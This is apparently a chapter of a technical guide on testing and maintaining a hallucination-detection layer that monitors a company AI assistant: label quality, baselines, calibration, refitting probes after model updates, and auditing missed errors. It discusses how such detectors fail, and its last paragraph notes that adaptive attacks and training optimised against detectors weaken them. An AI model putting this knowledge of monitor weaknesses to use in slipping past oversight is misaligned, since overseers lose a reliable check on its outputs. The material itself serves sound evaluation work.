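A false-positive rate of 2% might be acceptable for single answers, but a detector with that rate at each step would interrupt a third of error-free 20-step tasks. Interrupting only 5% of them would require a rate of about 0.25% per step, and a threshold that strict would miss more real errors.

In practice, alarms are unlikely to be independent. If the detector is prone to false alarms on one tool, they will cluster in tasks that use it. With a false-alarm rate of 2% per step, the share of 20-step tasks interrupted could range from 2%, if the same tasks trigger an alarm at every step, to 40%, if no task triggers more than one. The company therefore has to measure the rate on complete tasks.

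Pausing at fewer steps helps most. If only 3 of the 20 steps change data and the agent pauses only for flags on those, a 2% false-positive rate per step interrupts 6% of error-free tasks. Flags on the other steps can trigger an automatic retry or wait until the next step that changes data, when one person can review them together.

The threshold can also apply to a whole task. The company records the highest risk score in each of several hundred error-free tasks and chooses the threshold that 5% of those scores exceed. Long tasks have more chances to produce a high score, so they may need a separate threshold.

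Conformal risk control can use whole tasks as cases in the same way, with a loss of 1 when the agent finishes a task with an error that the layer did not stop. Chen and Li treat each problem and its complete output as one case, so their guarantee holds even though the tokens within an output depend on one another. The same reasoning applies to dependent steps within a task, but someone must then grade 999 complete tasks to provide 999 calibration cases.

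## Test the layer before release and keep it valid afterwards

The weights, thresholds and calibration curves of a verification layer all come from labelled answers. To find out how well the finished layer works, the company needs other labelled answers that played no part in building it. The test has six steps:

1. Sample questions from real use and collect the assistant's own answers to them.
2. Label the answers, and check any automatic labels against human ones.
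3. Keep related questions on the same side of the split between training and test data.
4. Compare the layer with very simple baselines, such as answer length.
5. Report results for each type of question.
6. Give every result a confidence interval.

Skipping a step can produce a high score that means little, as several studies of published detectors show.

### Use the assistant's own answers

A random sample from a pilot gives the company the right mix of topics, answer lengths and mistakes, which many public datasets lack because the company's model didn't write their answers.

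In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) tested 22 detectors on Llama-3.3-70B with six datasets. Four of the datasets supply a correct and a hallucinated answer to each question, so a detector can learn how the two kinds of answer differ in wording. To measure this, the researchers added a control that compares only the words of the answers, without access to the model. On HaluEval, whose answers came from ChatGPT, the control had an AUROC of 0.98. The researchers' own probe scored 0.96 on these ready-made answers, but only 0.62 when Llama wrote its own.

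A builder can check for this fault by training a simple classifier on the words of the answers alone, then running the detector again on fresh answers. If the word classifier does about as well as the detector, and the detector's score drops on fresh answers, the original score mostly reflected how the dataset was built.

Even datasets of freely written answers can give conflicting results. On RAGTruth, which contains answers based on documents, Hussain and Kantarcioglu measured an AUROC of 0.46 for the SAPLMA detector, while Li and colleagues measured 0.70 to 0.78 in the OpenHalDet benchmark. The two studies used different models, and Hussain and Kantarcioglu used expert labels while Li and colleagues took theirs from GPT-4o-mini. Either difference could explain the gap, so a builder shouldn't rely on a published score even when the dataset and detector are the same.

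The company also needs some deliberately difficult test sets. Kramár and colleagues used test sets that all differed from both the training data and the data used to choose thresholds. The company could collect long conversations, questions about new policies and cases where the search returns an old document. It should report these results separately, because only the random sample can show how the layer performs on ordinary traffic.

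### Check the labels before trusting a score

Many researchers label an answer by how many words it shares with a reference answer. The usual measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with or without other words in between. If that sequence has *L* words, the answer has *m* and the reference has *n*, the score is

$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2L}{m+n}$$

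A common rule treats an answer as wrong if the score is below 0.3. If the reference is "30 days", the wrong answer "60 days" shares one word with it and scores 2/4 = 0.5, so it counts as correct. The correct answer "You have 30 days from the date of purchase to submit a claim" scores 4/15 = 0.27, so it counts as wrong.

In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), Janiak and colleagues measured how much this matters. They collected answers from Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on three question-answering datasets, then scored the same detectors against word-overlap labels and against labels from a GPT-4o-mini judge. The table shows AUROCs on one of the datasets, a set of real Google searches. EigenScore measures how much the model's activations vary between samples.

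| Detector | Mistral, word overlap | Mistral, judge | Llama, word overlap | Llama, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| EigenScore | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.69 |

On Mistral's answers, perplexity scored slightly higher than semantic entropy with word-overlap labels but far lower with judge labels. Perplexity's score fell by 31% when the labels changed from word-overlap to judge. The paper reports the drop as 45.9% because it divides by the lower score instead of the original one.

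Janiak and colleagues also had three people check 200 of Mistral's answers, including many on which the two kinds of label disagreed. They rated as wrong only 40% of the answers that word overlap had marked as hallucinations, compared with 74% of those the judge had marked. Both percentages would probably be higher on a random sample, which would contain fewer disputed answers.

A builder can expose this fault by repeating the sentences in some correct answers and relabelling the answers. The labels should stay the same because the facts have not changed. When Janiak and colleagues repeated the content of Mistral's answers four times, the AUROC under word-overlap labels rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

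#### When label errors favour one detector

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, explain why some label errors do more damage than others. Errors that are unrelated to a detector's score pull its AUROC towards 0.5 but do not systematically favour any detector. If *A* is the true AUROC, α the share of answers labelled wrong that are really correct, and β the share labelled correct that are really wrong, the expected result is

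$$\text{measured AUROC} = 0.5 + (A-0.5)(1-\alpha-\beta)$$

Suppose the company's labels mark 2% of correct answers as wrong and 10% of wrong answers as correct. If 5% of the model's answers are wrong, then about 30% of the answers labeled wrong are actually correct (α ≈ 0.30), and about 0.5% of those labeled correct are actually wrong (β ≈ 0.005). Two detectors with true AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.75 would then have measured AUROCs of about 0.74 and 0.67. The label errors lower both scores but leave the detectors in the right order.

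The order can change if the same factor, such as answer length, affects both the label errors and the detector's score. Word overlap tends to mark long answers as wrong, and the raw probability of an answer shrinks with every token. A detector based on that probability therefore agrees with the labels more often than it should.

Santilli and colleagues tested eight detectors on four models and four datasets, with seven ways of labelling the answers. Answer length alone was competitive under labels based on word overlap or text embeddings, but ranked last under judge labels. Janiak and colleagues, however, found that length was still useful with judge labels. On Mistral, the average length of ten samples had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.73 for semantic entropy.

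Length may therefore predict real errors on some traffic and only labelling errors on other traffic. The company can tell which by comparing automatic and human labels separately for short and long answers. If the automatic labels are much less accurate on long answers, it should replace them before comparing detectors. It should also avoid labelling the test set with a judge that is already part of the layer, because the labels and the layer would then share mistakes.

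#### Ask the judge the right question

A judge can produce poor labels if its prompt uses the wrong definition of an error. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) collected human labels for three models' answers to 300 questions, 900 answers in total. They then gave seven judge models two prompts, one asking whether the reference supported everything in the answer and the other asking whether the answer was factually correct.

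If the reference is "30 days" and the assistant writes "30 days, and you need a receipt", then under the first prompt, the true remark about receipts counts as an error. With that prompt, GPT-5.4 marked 110 of Llama-3-8B's 166 correct answers as hallucinations. With the second prompt, it marked 20, and its agreement with the human labels rose from a Cohen's kappa of 0.31 to 0.78 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Two people who labelled a shared subset agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.81.

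Claude Opus 4.7 improved only from 0.71 to 0.76, because it already did well with the first prompt. A builder therefore can't assume that a strong judge will interpret a vague prompt correctly. Asking only whether the document supports an answer is appropriate when the assistant has to stay within that document, but the company should label answers to general questions for factual correctness.

Even the better prompt may not be accurate enough for ordinary traffic. GPT-5.4 marked 12% of the correct answers as wrong and caught 90% of the wrong ones. At those rates, it would mark about 11,400 of the company assistant's correct answers as wrong each day and catch 4,500 real errors. People should therefore review the answers the judge marks as wrong and a random sample of those it accepts.

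### Keep related questions together

Splitting the data by exact question, as when training a probe, is not always enough. Forty employees may ask about the expenses deadline in forty different ways, and a probe trained on some of these questions can score well on the rest by learning that the assistant gets this topic wrong.

Li, Ma and Wang's data poses a similar problem because the same invented identifiers could appear in both the training and test sets. When the researchers regrouped Qwen's data in other ways, including by identifier, the combined detector's advantage over its individual parts varied.

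The company should group questions by the policy, table or fact they concern, and keep each conversation whole. It can also train on older traffic and test on the latest month, which is closer to how it will use the layer. Scaling factors, word lists and other settings should come only from the training data, as they did in Li, Ma and Wang's study.

### Compare with baselines that ignore the evidence

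A detector can also exploit patterns in how a model arranges its answers. Models that describe images tend to mention prominent objects first and invent objects later. In *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested seven detectors on captions that six models wrote for 5,000 images. They also tested a baseline that used only the position of each object's name in the caption.

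| Detector | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Best detector based on output probabilities | 0.719 |
| Position in the caption | 0.797 |
| Position divided by caption length | 0.805 |
| Best white-box detector | 0.813 |

The best white-box detector, SVAR, adds up a word's attention to the image. Another, PAS, adds up the word's attention to earlier words in the caption. Both did only slightly better than the baseline, which used neither the image nor the meaning of the words. Chen and colleagues then ran three checks to see whether these detectors relied on position. The detailed results are for LLaVA-1.5-13B.

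- **Move the word.** The researchers deleted the sentences before an object's name, which moved the name closer to the start. In a second version, they replaced those sentences with uninformative text, which kept the name in about the same place. Comparing the two versions showed that position accounted for about 93% of the fall in SVAR's score and 98% of the fall in PAS's.
- **Remove the evidence.** They kept the caption but replaced the image with a blank grey one. SVAR and PAS performed almost as well as before, so they were making little use of the image.
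- **Change the order.** They asked the model to describe the smallest and least obvious objects first. Invented objects then appeared earlier in the caption, and both detectors fell to near chance.

These results come from image captions, but a builder can apply the same checks to text. Mistakes in the company assistant's long answers may also tend to come late, so a claim's position should be one of the baselines. The builder can also ask for the same facts in a different order. To test a detector that is supposed to compare an answer with a document, the builder can replace the document with an unrelated one. If the detector still ranks the answers almost as well, it isn't using the document.

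A detector that outperforms a baseline only slightly may still add information, so the builder should measure the two together. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, adding SVAR and PAS to the position baseline raised the area under the precision-recall curve only from 0.51 to 0.53. Adding the other five detectors as well raised it to 0.71.

### Report each type of question with an interval

The layer's overall AUROC can be high even if its scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones within any topic. Suppose 21% of the assistant's traffic is database questions, and it gets 20% of those wrong but only 1% of everything else. A detector that gives every database answer the same high score and every other answer the same low score would have an overall AUROC of 0.83. Within each group, the AUROC is 0.5 because all the scores are tied, so the company could use them to identify which topic to watch but not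 to choose which answers within it to check.

Results for each type require enough errors of that type. If the layer catches 35 of 50 errors, its recall is 70%, with a 95% interval of about 56% to 81%. If it catches 140 of 200, the interval narrows to 63% to 76%. A random sample with 50 errors may contain only three or four about payroll, so the company should label extra payroll answers.

The resampling method for conditional gain also gives an interval for the difference between two detectors. On TruthfulQA, Hussain and Kantarcioglu measured an AUROC of 0.751 for SAPLMA (interval 0.727 to 0.773) and 0.729 for their own probe (0.703 to 0.753). Because these intervals overlap, a company would have little reason to prefer either one on accuracy.

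Resampling the test set does not account for random variation between training runs. Li and colleagues ran OpenHalDet with one random seed, so the small differences they found between trained detectors might not recur with other seeds. The company can train its probe several times with different seeds and report the spread of the results.

### How well signals transfer

A layer will have to handle topics that were not in its training data. Bhatnagar and colleagues found that probes transferred fairly well between sets of factual questions, while Dubanowska and colleagues found performance close to random on unfamiliar data. *PARALLAX* reports results that vary just as widely. The table shows how well its probe detected errors in HaluBench, a dataset covering several subjects, after training on each of the six datasets.

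| Training data | AUROC on HaluBench |
|---|---|
| HaluBench itself | 0.80 |
| HaluEval, general questions | 0.73 |
| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions | 0.59 |
| Legal questions | 0.35 |
| MedHallu, medical questions | 0.33 |
| RAGTruth, answers based on documents | 0.31 |

An AUROC of 0.31 is worse than having no detector, because the probe usually ranks a correct answer as riskier than a wrong one. These numbers are a rough guide, since the same probe scores 0.915 on HaluBench in the paper's main results. In the other direction, the probe trained on HaluBench scored 0.48 to 0.60 on the other five datasets. But probes trained on those datasets did little better on them, at 0.40 to 0.64, so the low scores do not show that transfer was the problem.

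Output signals need no training, but their quality also changes with the model and the task. The next table gives AUROCs from OpenHalDet. Li and colleagues trained SAPLMA separately for each model and dataset.

| Signal and task | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, tool calls | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Perplexity, multilingual questions | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
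| Model's verdict on its own answer, retrieved documents | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| SAPLMA, tool calls | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| SAPLMA, multilingual questions | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.75 |

Perplexity did better on tool calls than on multilingual questions for three of the models, but worse for Llama-3.2-3B. A company that switched between these models could therefore lose a useful signal even if it adjusted the threshold perfectly.

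There is less evidence about whether detectors work across languages. OpenHalDet includes one multilingual dataset, but its training and test answers come from the same mix of languages. *PARALLAX* covers only English. Neither study tests a detector trained on English answers on German ones, so a company that plans to use one this way should label some German answers before relying on the detector.

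Evidence about successive versions of one model is also missing, and the closest results compare different models. HALT lost most of its advantage when Shapiro and colleagues moved it from Llama to Qwen, while Rathmayr and colleagues' probe lost little on answers from an unfamiliar model. That probe reads a separate open model, whose activations do not change when the company replaces its assistant.

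### What to refit after a model update

New training can change where a model stores the information that a probe uses. In the earlier three-number example, the activation (0.8, −1.2, 0.5) had a risk of 65%. Suppose an updated model stores the same information but swaps the first two numbers. With the old weights **w** = (1.5, −0.5, 2.0) and constant *b* = −2.2, the probe now computes

$$z = -1.8 - 0.4 + 1.0 - 2.2 = -3.4, \qquad p = \sigma(-3.4) = 0.03$$

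The estimated risk falls from 65% to 3%, although the new model could write exactly the same answer. Real updates change thousands of numbers in less orderly ways. The old probe may still work after light fine-tuning, but the company has to test it to find out. If the new model's activations have a different length, the old probe can't run at all.

The design of a probe transfers more reliably than its weights. When Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained the same kind of probe separately on 12 models, its AUROC on HaluBench ranged from 0.77 to 0.92. The company can keep its training code and labelling process but should collect answers from the new model and retrain the probe.

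The right threshold for an output score also changes with the model. A new model may write longer answers, assign higher probabilities to its tokens or make fewer mistakes. The old threshold could then flag far too many answers or almost none, even if the new scores rank answers just as well. Janiak and colleagues found that perplexity had a correlation of 0.84 with answer length on Llama but −0.42 on Mistral, so a perplexity threshold would tend to flag long answers from Llama and short ones from Mistral.

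Compressing a model can also affect a probe. Hussain and Kantarcioglu ran their models at 4-bit precision to save memory, but Qwen3-32B produced invalid activations at several layers on one dataset. They had to extract those activations again at 8-bit precision.

| Change | Probe | Score based on output |
|---|---|---|
| New model weights | Retrain on the new model's answers, then recalibrate | Measure its AUROC again, then refit the calibration and threshold |
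| Same weights, different compression | Test on new activations and retrain if ranking has worsened | Test and refit if the scores have moved |
| New prompt, tools or document index | Test and recalibrate | Test and recalibrate |
| New topic or language | Label examples and test before relying on it | Label examples and test before relying on it |

Before updating the model, the company can run a saved set of questions through both the old and new versions. The new version's answers must be labeled separately, because the existing labels describe what the old model wrote. The company can then run the refitted layer in shadow mode before letting it block anything.

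A customer of a closed API may not know when the model has changed. The customer can send the same few hundred questions every week and compare the distributions of answer length and risk score. A sudden shift in either is a reason to label new answers, but stability is weaker evidence that the model hasn't changed, since it can make different mistakes without changing either measure.

### Estimate the errors that the layer misses

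In the cascade example, the layer flags 4,375 answers a day and releases the other 95,625. The company can measure the layer's precision by reviewing the flagged answers, but to estimate recall it also has to check a random sample of the released ones.

Suppose the company checks 1,000 of them and finds 16 errors, or 1.6%. For an observed share *p̂* in a sample of *n*, the Wilson method gives the 95% interval

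$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

The true error rate among released answers is therefore likely to lie between about 1.0% and 2.6%. Multiplying by 95,625 gives roughly 940 to 2,470 missed errors a day. If the company knows from its reviews that the layer caught 3,500 errors, recall lies between

$$\frac{3{,}500}{3{,}500+2{,}470} \approx 59\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{3{,}500}{3{,}500+940} \approx 79\%$$

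The best single estimate is 70%. Checking 4,000 answers and finding 64 errors would narrow the range to about 64% to 74%. The company could spread the checks over a month, sampling answers from each day, as long as neither the model nor the layer changes in that time.

The auditors should check each answer against the policy or database without seeing its risk score, because a low score could make them less careful. They will still miss some errors. If they recognise only 80% of errors, the 16 they find represent about 20, and the estimated recall falls from 70% to 65%. The company can measure the auditors' recognition rate by giving them answers with known errors, as in the review queue.

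If an audit of 300 released payroll answers finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, because the upper 95% confidence limit is roughly 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of answers audited.

The company may want to sample more heavily just below the threshold, where it expects to find more errors for training. It then has to weight the results. Suppose it checks 500 of the 20,000 riskiest released answers and finds 20 errors, then checks 500 of the other 75,625 and finds 5. The estimated number of missed errors is

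$$20{,}000 \times \frac{20}{500} + 75{,}625 \times \frac{5}{500} \approx 1{,}556$$

Treating the 25 errors as one random sample of 1,000 would give an estimate of about 2,391. The weighted estimate is hardly more precise than one from a simple random sample, but the company has found 25 errors instead of about 16.

The company should repeat the audit even if the model stays the same, because topics, documents and the way employees phrase their questions change. Detectors also weaken when users or training optimize against them. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge in their misuse-detection study that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks.
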